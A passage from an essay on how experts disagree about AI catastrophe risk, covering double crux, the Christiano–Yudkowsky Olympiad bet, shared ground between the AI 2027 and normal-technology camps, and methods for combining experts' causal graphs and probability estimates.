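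One critic proposed a way to check whether the cruxes people name are strict cruxes. Under the strict definition, a person would reject a claim if its crux were false, so they can't consistently think the claim is more probable than the crux. Imagine an expert who puts catastrophe at 40%, calls a sudden jump in AI capabilities a strict crux, and gives the jump a 25% chance. At least 15 of the 40 percentage points must come from futures without a jump, so the jump is a strong reason but not a strict crux. The critic offered 5-to-1 odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by trained people would break this rule, but nobody seems to have run the test.

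Even when both people have cruxes, their cruxes may not overlap, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps. Cotra and Narayanan's exchange about cybersecurity is a milder case of the same problem.

A proposed crux can also restate the conclusion. Answering "Will people permanently lose control of AI?" would settle almost any argument about AI catastrophe, but nobody could answer it much sooner than the original question. The question of whether progress will be gradual enough to give a warning has some of the same problem. CFAR's last step, looking for a crux behind the crux, is meant to deal with this, but each time the pair repeats it, they may find that they have no crux in common.

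People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. Someone may name a respectable argument when their belief rests on an intuition or on trust in certain colleagues. Imagining that the crux is false, as CFAR recommends, is a weak check because people's answers about imagined events can be unstable, as they were in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

### Replies and revisions

CFAR's instructors replied that single cruxes are more common than they seem, because many reasons can depend on one assumption. A person has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them become irrelevant if they turn out to be on the Moon. Narayanan's optimism may work this way. He expects defences to improve, warnings to appear and governments to respond, and all three depend on AI developing slowly enough, which would be a single node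 in a graph.

The instructors also described a case in which two people arguing about open borders discovered that they disagreed about how many more people would immigrate, and settled that question with published statistics and a rough calculation. One instructor thought the method worked best for people with similar goals who were deciding what to do, which describes colleagues better than two camps in a public dispute.

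Another defence was that looking for cruxes gets people to define their terms and ask what would change their own minds, which they tend not to do when just told to. The critics answered that these habits are valuable with or without double crux. They preferred an approach they had seen good philosophers use, in which each person names the considerations that most affect their view. The pair starts with those on which they differ most and might plausibly change their minds, and goes on to the next when progress slows. This suits beliefs that rest on many weak considerations, and resembles working through a graph in order of how much each node contributes to the disagreement.

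CFAR's teaching later moved closer to the critics' view. In its workshops, CFAR began to teach that people often don't find a double crux and can make progress with a crux that only one of them holds. The instructor who had done the most to develop the method reported more often using an approach in which one person tries to understand the other's intuitions, without the other needing to know any technique.

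There seems to be no controlled trial comparing double crux with ordinary discussion. CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and to more than a thousand including short courses. About half of the participants in its data found a double crux, and those who found a disagreement or a double crux tended to rate the conversation as more valuable. Instructors also cited an informal comparison with a session on the benefits of good reasoning habits. This is weak evidence, because participants had chosen to attend and the workshop organizers collected the ratings. The ratings also don't measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

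### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to find a question that would separate their views. Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the economy fairly gradually. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to AI far beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and didn't expect the training run until after people had faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until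 the end of the world was close. Each had evidently misjudged what the other's model predicted, which is useful to learn even if it doesn't lead to a bet.

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

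Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his views, which people rarely do:

| | Before | After a gold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of a hard takeoff | 30% | 50% |

If these numbers are consistent, the absence of a gold would have lowered Christiano's estimate for a hard takeoff only to about 28%. If Yudkowsky's estimate was above 50% and would not have changed either way, then with a compromise probability of 11% for a gold, the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the two men by about 0.7 percentage points. Christiano himself thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas that attract heavy investment.

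In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that its model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Google's model got the same score, 35 out of 42, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet on the gold medal.

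The result doesn't seem to have settled any broader disagreement. Christiano doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he changed his views as he had predicted. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that AI systems were already performing at about this level, and that people who had followed the field should therefore have changed their minds earlier. One reader of the original bet said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

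Christiano is now much more alarmed about the risk. In November 2026, he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if development did not slow. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures that month he called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

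Mathematics did help change Christiano's mind, but the evidence was much stronger than the Olympiad result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to a finding by METR and to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. He is now much closer to Yudkowsky about how soon superintelligence could arrive, but they still seem to differ about what would follow. Christiano's figures allow for superintelligence without a takeover, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The bet was about how fast AI would progress, so it could not have tested that disagreement.

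### Common ground that left the dispute open

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, describe very different futures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, argues that AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

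Members of both groups attended a workshop that July and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed. Authors from both sides then published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. They first had to define "strong AGI", because people had been using the phrase for different things. They took it to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, at virtually any task they do. Among other things, they agreed that:

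- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be.
- AI systems may soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, yet still sometimes fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight in 2029.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
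- Companies should disclose more about safety, and a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether strong AGI is near and how anyone could build it. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research inside companies, and its authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also disagree about what would keep a strong AGI under control. Kapoor and Narayanan have more faith in safeguards that don't depend on alignment, while *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail against increasingly superhuman systems.

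Cotra and Narayanan had arrived at much the same question about real-world learning, so this looks like a real double crux. The two sides agree that strong AGI within a decade would make the world very abnormal, but disagree about whether it will come. They lack early evidence. A reliable personal assistant would be a big shift for Narayanan, but the *AI 2027* side wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably in 2029, so the absence of such an assistant would barely affect its view. The two sides said they were still working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

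Opponents can agree and still both be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the results that impressed Christiano had contradicted that forecast by November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, which may be why the two sides agreed on so many particulars but kept their different pictures of the future.

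Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil could both state a crux of their disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked them why they expected such different futures. Erdil named the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly, with roughly the same chips and data, that ten years of progress might take six months. He put its probability over the next three years at 10–20% and said Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They also disagreed about how well AI systems far more powerful than people would treat people, so even if they learned that a singularity was coming, they would still disagree about whether it would be a disaster.

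The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts has also narrowed since *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023), probably more because of events than argument. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was four years away and Erdil's was 40. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. These are different milestones, so the comparison is rough. A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* found that its cruxes were still unresolved, but that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

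### Help from language models

Language models may make it easier to find a test that both sides accept. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used them in a dispute between two groups of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The psychologists disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community.

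The models extracted each side's claims, organised them, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and more so when the minority in the picture was also a minority where they lived. The two groups' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

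Mellers and colleagues did not include an adversarial collaboration without AI for comparison, so the study can't show how much the models helped. The groups could also run the decisive experiment, which experts on AI catastrophe can't do. A model might help Cotra and Narayanan design a better test of transfer, but it couldn't supply the result.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of a tool that suggests cruxes to two people in a dispute. The closest evidence is from Hickman and Agrawal's small forecasting event, which tested how informative a model's questions were, not whether they brought two people closer to agreement. A fair test would give some pairs of experts cruxes suggested by a model and leave other pairs to find their own, then check whether learning the answers changed the experts' minds as they had predicted.

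## Combining several experts' graphs into one

A government that consults ten experts on AI risk may want a single graph and a single probability to base its policy on. Some obvious ways to combine the experts' graphs produce one that contradicts a belief all ten share. Any single graph also hides who disagreed with whom.

### Voting on arrows

The simplest method is a majority vote on each arrow. Suppose three experts draw graphs linking a race between labs, weak oversight and distrust between governments. The first thinks a race weakens oversight, which leads to distrust. The second thinks weak oversight leads to distrust, which leads to a race. The third thinks distrust leads to a race, which weakens oversight. Each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, so the combined graph is a loop, even though no expert drew one.

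| Arrow | First expert: A→B→C | Second expert: B→C→A | Third expert: C→A→B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B→C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C→A | no | yes | yes | yes |

None of the three experts' graphs has a loop, but the arrows that two of the three experts voted for form one. The panel can't turn the combined graph into a Bayesian network, because each node's probabilities would depend on the node before it and no node comes first.

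Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, give a similar example about the causes of famine. They then prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider four conditions that a rule for combining graphs might meet:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs.
- Acyclicity: the combined graph never has a loop.
- Unbiasedness: whether an arrow goes into the combined graph depends only on what the experts think about that arrow (independence), and the rule treats "arrow" and "no arrow" alike (neutrality).
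- Non-dictatorship: the rule doesn't simply copy the same expert's graph every time.

If there are three or more variables, no rule meets all four conditions, so a panel has to decide which one to give up. The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's result about voting on preferences.

Universal domain is the easiest condition to give up when the experts already agree on something. If they agree on the order in which events happen, and only draw arrows from earlier events to later ones, no voting threshold can produce a loop. They could agree on an order for "developers deploy a system" and "catastrophe", but not for racing and distrust, since either can come first. Majority voting also avoids loops if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every possible arrow, those who accept it are all on one side of those who don't. The majority graph is then the graph of the expert in the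 middle.

A panel can give up neutrality by requiring more than a simple majority to include an arrow. With m variables, the combined graph is certain to have no loops only if each arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. For three variables, that is more than two-thirds. For 150 variables, a panel of up to 150 experts would have to agree unanimously on every arrow it included, and the combined graph might have hardly any arrows.

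If the panel gives up independence, it can vote on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. In the example, if the panel votes on A→B and then B→C, it has to reject C→A and ends up with the first expert's graph. A different order would give the second or third expert's graph, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. The panel could instead pick the loop-free graph with the smallest total structural Hamming distance from the experts' graphs, counting a reversed arrow as two differences. Here the three experts' graphs tie, each with a total distance of 4, so the panel would still need a way to choose between them.

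Bradley and colleagues are reluctant to allow loops, which causal graphs don't normally contain. They think it may sometimes be acceptable to adopt one trusted expert's arrows, as long as all the experts contribute to the probabilities.

Alrajeh and colleagues reply that neutrality isn't a reasonable requirement. They think it sensible to include an arrow between two shared variables only if both experts drew it. That rule isn't neutral, since one expert can keep an arrow out but can't put one in. They are probably right that the panel should treat "arrow" and "no arrow" differently, but their rule may be wrong to favor "no arrow". Experts often leave out an arrow because they never thought of it, which is a reason to give more weight to the expert who drew it. Their method also can't merge incompatible models, so in practice it doesn't satisfy universal domain either, although they count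 that condition as met.

Voting can also erase something that every expert believes. Suppose three experts all think that a race raises the risk of catastrophe. One thinks it does so through harmful aims, another through failed oversight, and the third through war. Each arrow gets one vote out of three, so the majority graph is empty and implies that preventing a race would achieve nothing. Bradley and colleagues describe this kind of case but offer no concrete proposal for it. One remedy is to ask the experts about the overall effect of a race before they vote on the steps in between.

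### Averaging the numbers

Experts who accept the same graph may still disagree about its probabilities. In this example, a catastrophe happens exactly when A and B both happen, and both experts think A and B are independent.

| | A | B | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second expert | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If we average the experts' answers about catastrophe, we get 41%. If we average their numbers for A and for B and then multiply, we get 50% × 50%, or 25%.

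The two results differ because averaging two models in which A and B are independent usually gives a model in which they are not. Somebody who gives each expert an even chance of being right will put B at 50%. If A happens, the first expert's chance of being right rises to 90%, and the probability of B rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. Averaging node by node leaves out this connection, so it treats each expert's errors about A and B as unrelated.

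Averaging the answers gives the higher risk when the expert who worries more about A also worries more about B. This was true of Bostrom and Goertzel, whose figures give 31% averaged by answer and 26% averaged by node. When one expert worries more about A and the other more about B, averaging by node gives the higher risk. For example, if one expert says 90% for A and 10% for B, and the other says the reverse, both put the risk of catastrophe at 9%. Averaging node by node gives 25%, far higher than either expert's estimate.

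### What an average does to the graph

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, study what happens to Bayesian networks under the two best-known methods of averaging. Both work on complete stories, such as "A happens and B doesn't". The linear pool is an ordinary weighted average of the experts' probabilities for each story s:

P(s) = w₁ × P₁(s) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(s)

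The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, using the weights as exponents, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ

In both formulas the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the first example gives:

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe, pooling the complete models | 41% | 25% |
| Risk of catastrophe, pooling only the experts' totals | 41% | 17% |
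| Probability of B given A, if we pool the models first | 82% | 50% |
| Probability of B given A, if the experts update first | 50% | 50% |

The linear pool gives the same risk whether we pool the experts' whole models or only their total risk estimates. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether we update on new evidence before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof by Christian Genest that any method with both properties must either always match one expert's view or sometimes depart from a view all the experts share.

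Pooling can also add arrows that every expert left out. Pennock and Wellman prove that no method can preserve every independence between events that all the experts accept if it also meets three mild conditions. The method must match the experts when they agree completely, it must not always copy the same expert, and the relative probability it gives two stories must depend only on the probabilities the experts give those two stories. A linear pool generally needs a graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes, even when all the experts drew the same sparse graph.

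The logarithmic pool does better because it preserves chains and common causes, but it doesn't preserve common effects, and every AND gate in a fault tree is a common effect. Suppose two experts agree that A and B are independent and that each has a 50% chance. They disagree only about the chance that A and B together would cause a catastrophe, which one puts at 90% and the other at 10%. The logarithmic pool gives less weight to outcomes whose probabilities the experts disagree about, so it lowers the chance that A and B both happen. The probability of A falls to 44%, although both experts said 50%. A and B are also no longer independent, since learning that A has happened lowers the probability of B from 44% to 37.5%.

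Averaging each conditional probability table separately keeps the shared graph, but the combined forecast depends on how the experts drew it. In one of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two experts draw an arrow from one event to another, and averaging their tables gives a 30% chance that both events happen. If both experts reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables without changing their beliefs about what will happen, the same method gives 33%.

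Averaging by table is easier to defend if the arrows stand for causes, because the experts then can't reverse them at will. Bradley and colleagues recommend a version in which the panel first agrees on the arrows, then averages the experts' numbers separately for each line of each table. The panel can give specialists more weight on the nodes they know best. In the paper's famine example, climatologists would get more weight on rainfall and political scientists more on conflict.

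Combining graphs becomes difficult when an expert has to fill in a table for an arrow they reject. For example, a panel may have agreed that racing causes harmful aims, while one member thinks that harmful aims cause racing. With the numbers used earlier for this dispute, that member would put the probability of harmful aims given a race at 40% if the question is about observing a race and 30% if it is about causing one. A colleague who accepts the arrow would say 40% to both, so their disagreement shows only when the question is about causing a race. Bradley and colleagues add a third reading, in which the expert supposes that the panel's graph is right, but they say it is unclear how to derive that answer from the expert's own model.

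The right average depends on how the panel will use it. For a forecast of catastrophe, averaging the experts' final probabilities is usually safer, because each one already reflects how that expert's views on different nodes are related. Averaging the probability tables node by node makes more sense for planning an intervention, provided the experts agree on the arrows and each knows most about a different part of the graph. The logarithmic pool suits a panel that will keep updating on shared evidence, but one expert can rule out a possibility for the whole panel by giving it a probability of zero.

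### Building one graph together

A panel can also build one graph together instead of combining finished ones. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to help researchers find out whether experts agreed. Panel members never meet and don't know who the others are. Each member answers privately, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and members can then revise their answers. Most changes come in the second round, and few panels go beyond three rounds. The facilitator usually averages the final answers, giving everyone equal weight.

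Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to whoever is most senior or most stubborn. Earlier research found that Delphi panels generally produced better short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities than open discussion or an average of first answers. The summary can be just an average, but Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that the panellists' detailed reasoning is the best guide to the truth. That reasoning would also help anyone studying disagreement, since an expert who sees only an average learns that others differ but not why.

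Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, adapted the procedure for Bayesian networks. BARD is an online system for small groups with no training in such networks, and the US intelligence agencies' research body paid for its early development. It has six steps:

1. Explore the problem and list hypotheses and evidence.
2. Choose the variables.
3. Draw the arrows.
4. Fill in the conditional probability tables.
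5. Try out scenarios and see whether the network's answers make sense.
6. Write a report.

At each step, members work alone before they can see the others' work. They then discuss their work under pseudonyms and can revise it or go back to an earlier step. A facilitator assembles the group's version. The facilitator should encourage members to resolve disagreements themselves, but can make the final decision by combining their work or adopting one person's.

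Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested BARD on 256 people. They assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD. The other 58, the control group, worked alone with ordinary office software and, if they wished, pen-and-paper techniques. Over five weeks, participants wrote reports on three problems in probabilistic reasoning, and outside raters marked the reports against a list of correct answers and points. The BARD teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the control group's scores.

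These are very large effects, but the comparison was between teams with BARD and individuals without it, so some of the advantage may come from working in a team. Two other experiments suggest that both parts of the system help. People who used BARD alone beat people with a word processor by about 0.8 standard deviations. In the other, people improved their choice of variables and arrows after seeing other people's.

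The problems also had correct answers. In one of BARD's training problems, an athlete fails two drug tests, which raises the probability of cheating to 96%. It falls to 49% when we learn that the athlete had taken a medicine that can trigger a positive result. The problem states the rates of cheating and of test errors, so the difficulty is in combining them correctly. The main experiment also supplied its probabilities, so it showed that BARD helps people work out what follows from numbers they all accept, whereas experts on AI risk disagree about the numbers.

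When a panel agrees on a graph, its members may have changed their minds, come to understand a question in the same way, or simply stopped arguing. All three can happen in BARD. Members can copy parts of each other's networks, which saves work but makes the networks look more alike than the members' beliefs are. The facilitator can settle a dispute that the members haven't resolved. If nobody fills in a row of a probability table, the software spreads the missing probability evenly, so a blank for a true-or-false node becomes 50%, which may not be anybody's view.

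An organiser can check whether members really agree by keeping each member's graph from before and after the discussion. A tuberculosis project described by Bayesian Intelligence collected both: the experts gave their own networks, saw a combined one and revised their own, and the organisers then combined the revised versions. The organiser should also question each member privately afterwards, because even a revised graph may be partly a concession to the group. Two members could sign the same graph even though one expects a treaty to halve the risk and the other expects it to have no effect.

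### Panels on AI risk

Combining real estimates of AI risk shows how much the choice of method can matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nate Soares both gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, and their overall probabilities were 0.5% and 69%. Averaging their numbers for each premise gives 55%, 90%, 65%, 80%, 57.5% and 75%.

| How we combine Aschenbrenner and Soares | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each premise, then multiply | 11% |
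| Average the two totals | 35% |
| Logarithmic pool of the two totals | 10% |

The first two figures differ by a factor of three because Soares gave the higher probability for every premise. The 11% is about 20 times one reviewer's estimate and a sixth of the other's, but someone who sees only that figure might mistake it for a moderate view that both reviewers would accept.

Medians have a similar problem. We can't tell from the superforecasters' medians for the six premises whether the same people were optimistic about every premise or different people were optimistic about each.

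Researchers who use Bayesian networks to estimate the harm from AI face these choices at every node. If experts read a node's label differently, as Krys conceded they often do, averaging their answers mixes estimates of different things. A Delphi discussion could help, because experts who explain their numbers may notice that they were answering different questions. If their estimates then converge, the organisers should record that the wording caused the original gap. Otherwise readers may conclude that an expert changed their mind about AI.

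### Keeping the disagreement visible

A panel can publish the range of answers at each node alongside the average. This would show where experts differ, but not how far apart their overall risk estimates are. In the two-node example, suppose the answers at each node are 90% and 10%. If one expert gives the higher answer at both nodes, the two risk estimates are 81% and 1%. If each expert gives the higher answer at one node, both estimates are 9%. The ranges for A and B are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the panel has to publish each expert's full set of answers, under a pseudonym if necessary.

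Another option is to keep several complete models and give each a weight. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest weighting each model by how reliable the policymaker considers its expert, then using the weights to calculate the probability that an intervention will work. Friedenberg and Halpern also propose a way to weight models when some are incompatible.

The three equivalent versions of the four-node model predict that preventing a race would reduce the risk from 6.5% to 3%, 4% or 4.5%. With equal weights, the average is about 3.8%. A government might support a treaty only if it cut the risk to 4% or less, and the same weights give a two in three chance that it would. A single combined graph would give only one prediction for the treaty, so it couldn't show that chance. But the weights come from somebody's judgment, and observation alone can't improve them for equivalent models.

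*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides is certain to have a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 17%. Up to four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of rolling a star is 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability is 33%.

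For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts these to a probability with C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, and Lohn shows that they could in principle have had the same belief:

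| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

With these numbers, the two groups would agree about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the strength of the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this, and their stated arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ.

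The example depends heavily on the conversion formula. If we split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' probability would be about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%. An analyst therefore can't recover the three numbers from an expert's probability alone. Lohn's advice that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome doesn't depend on the formula.

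Combining these numbers brings back the problem of choosing a method. The usual rules multiply the experts' numbers but differ in how they handle the conflict, which is the share of cases in which one expert is certain of an outcome that the other rules out. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. If the two experts who put the risk at 81% and 1% admit no ignorance, the conflict is about 80%. Dempster's rule then gives a belief and a plausibility of 4%, so the combined view looks precise and nearly reassuring. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.8% and a plausibility of 81%, which at least shows that something is unresolved.

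Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but most experts on AI risk have read the same papers. Lohn recommends a version of the logarithmic pool for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Lohn also acknowledges that the variety of rules, some with paradoxical results, is an important shortcoming.

Lohn's questions may be more useful for individual arrows than for the final outcome. An expert who has studied whether racing weakens oversight and found no effect would report strong evidence against that arrow, while one who never considered it would report almost complete ignorance. Both would leave the arrow out of their graphs and count as a "no" in a vote, but only the first disagrees with a colleague who drew it.
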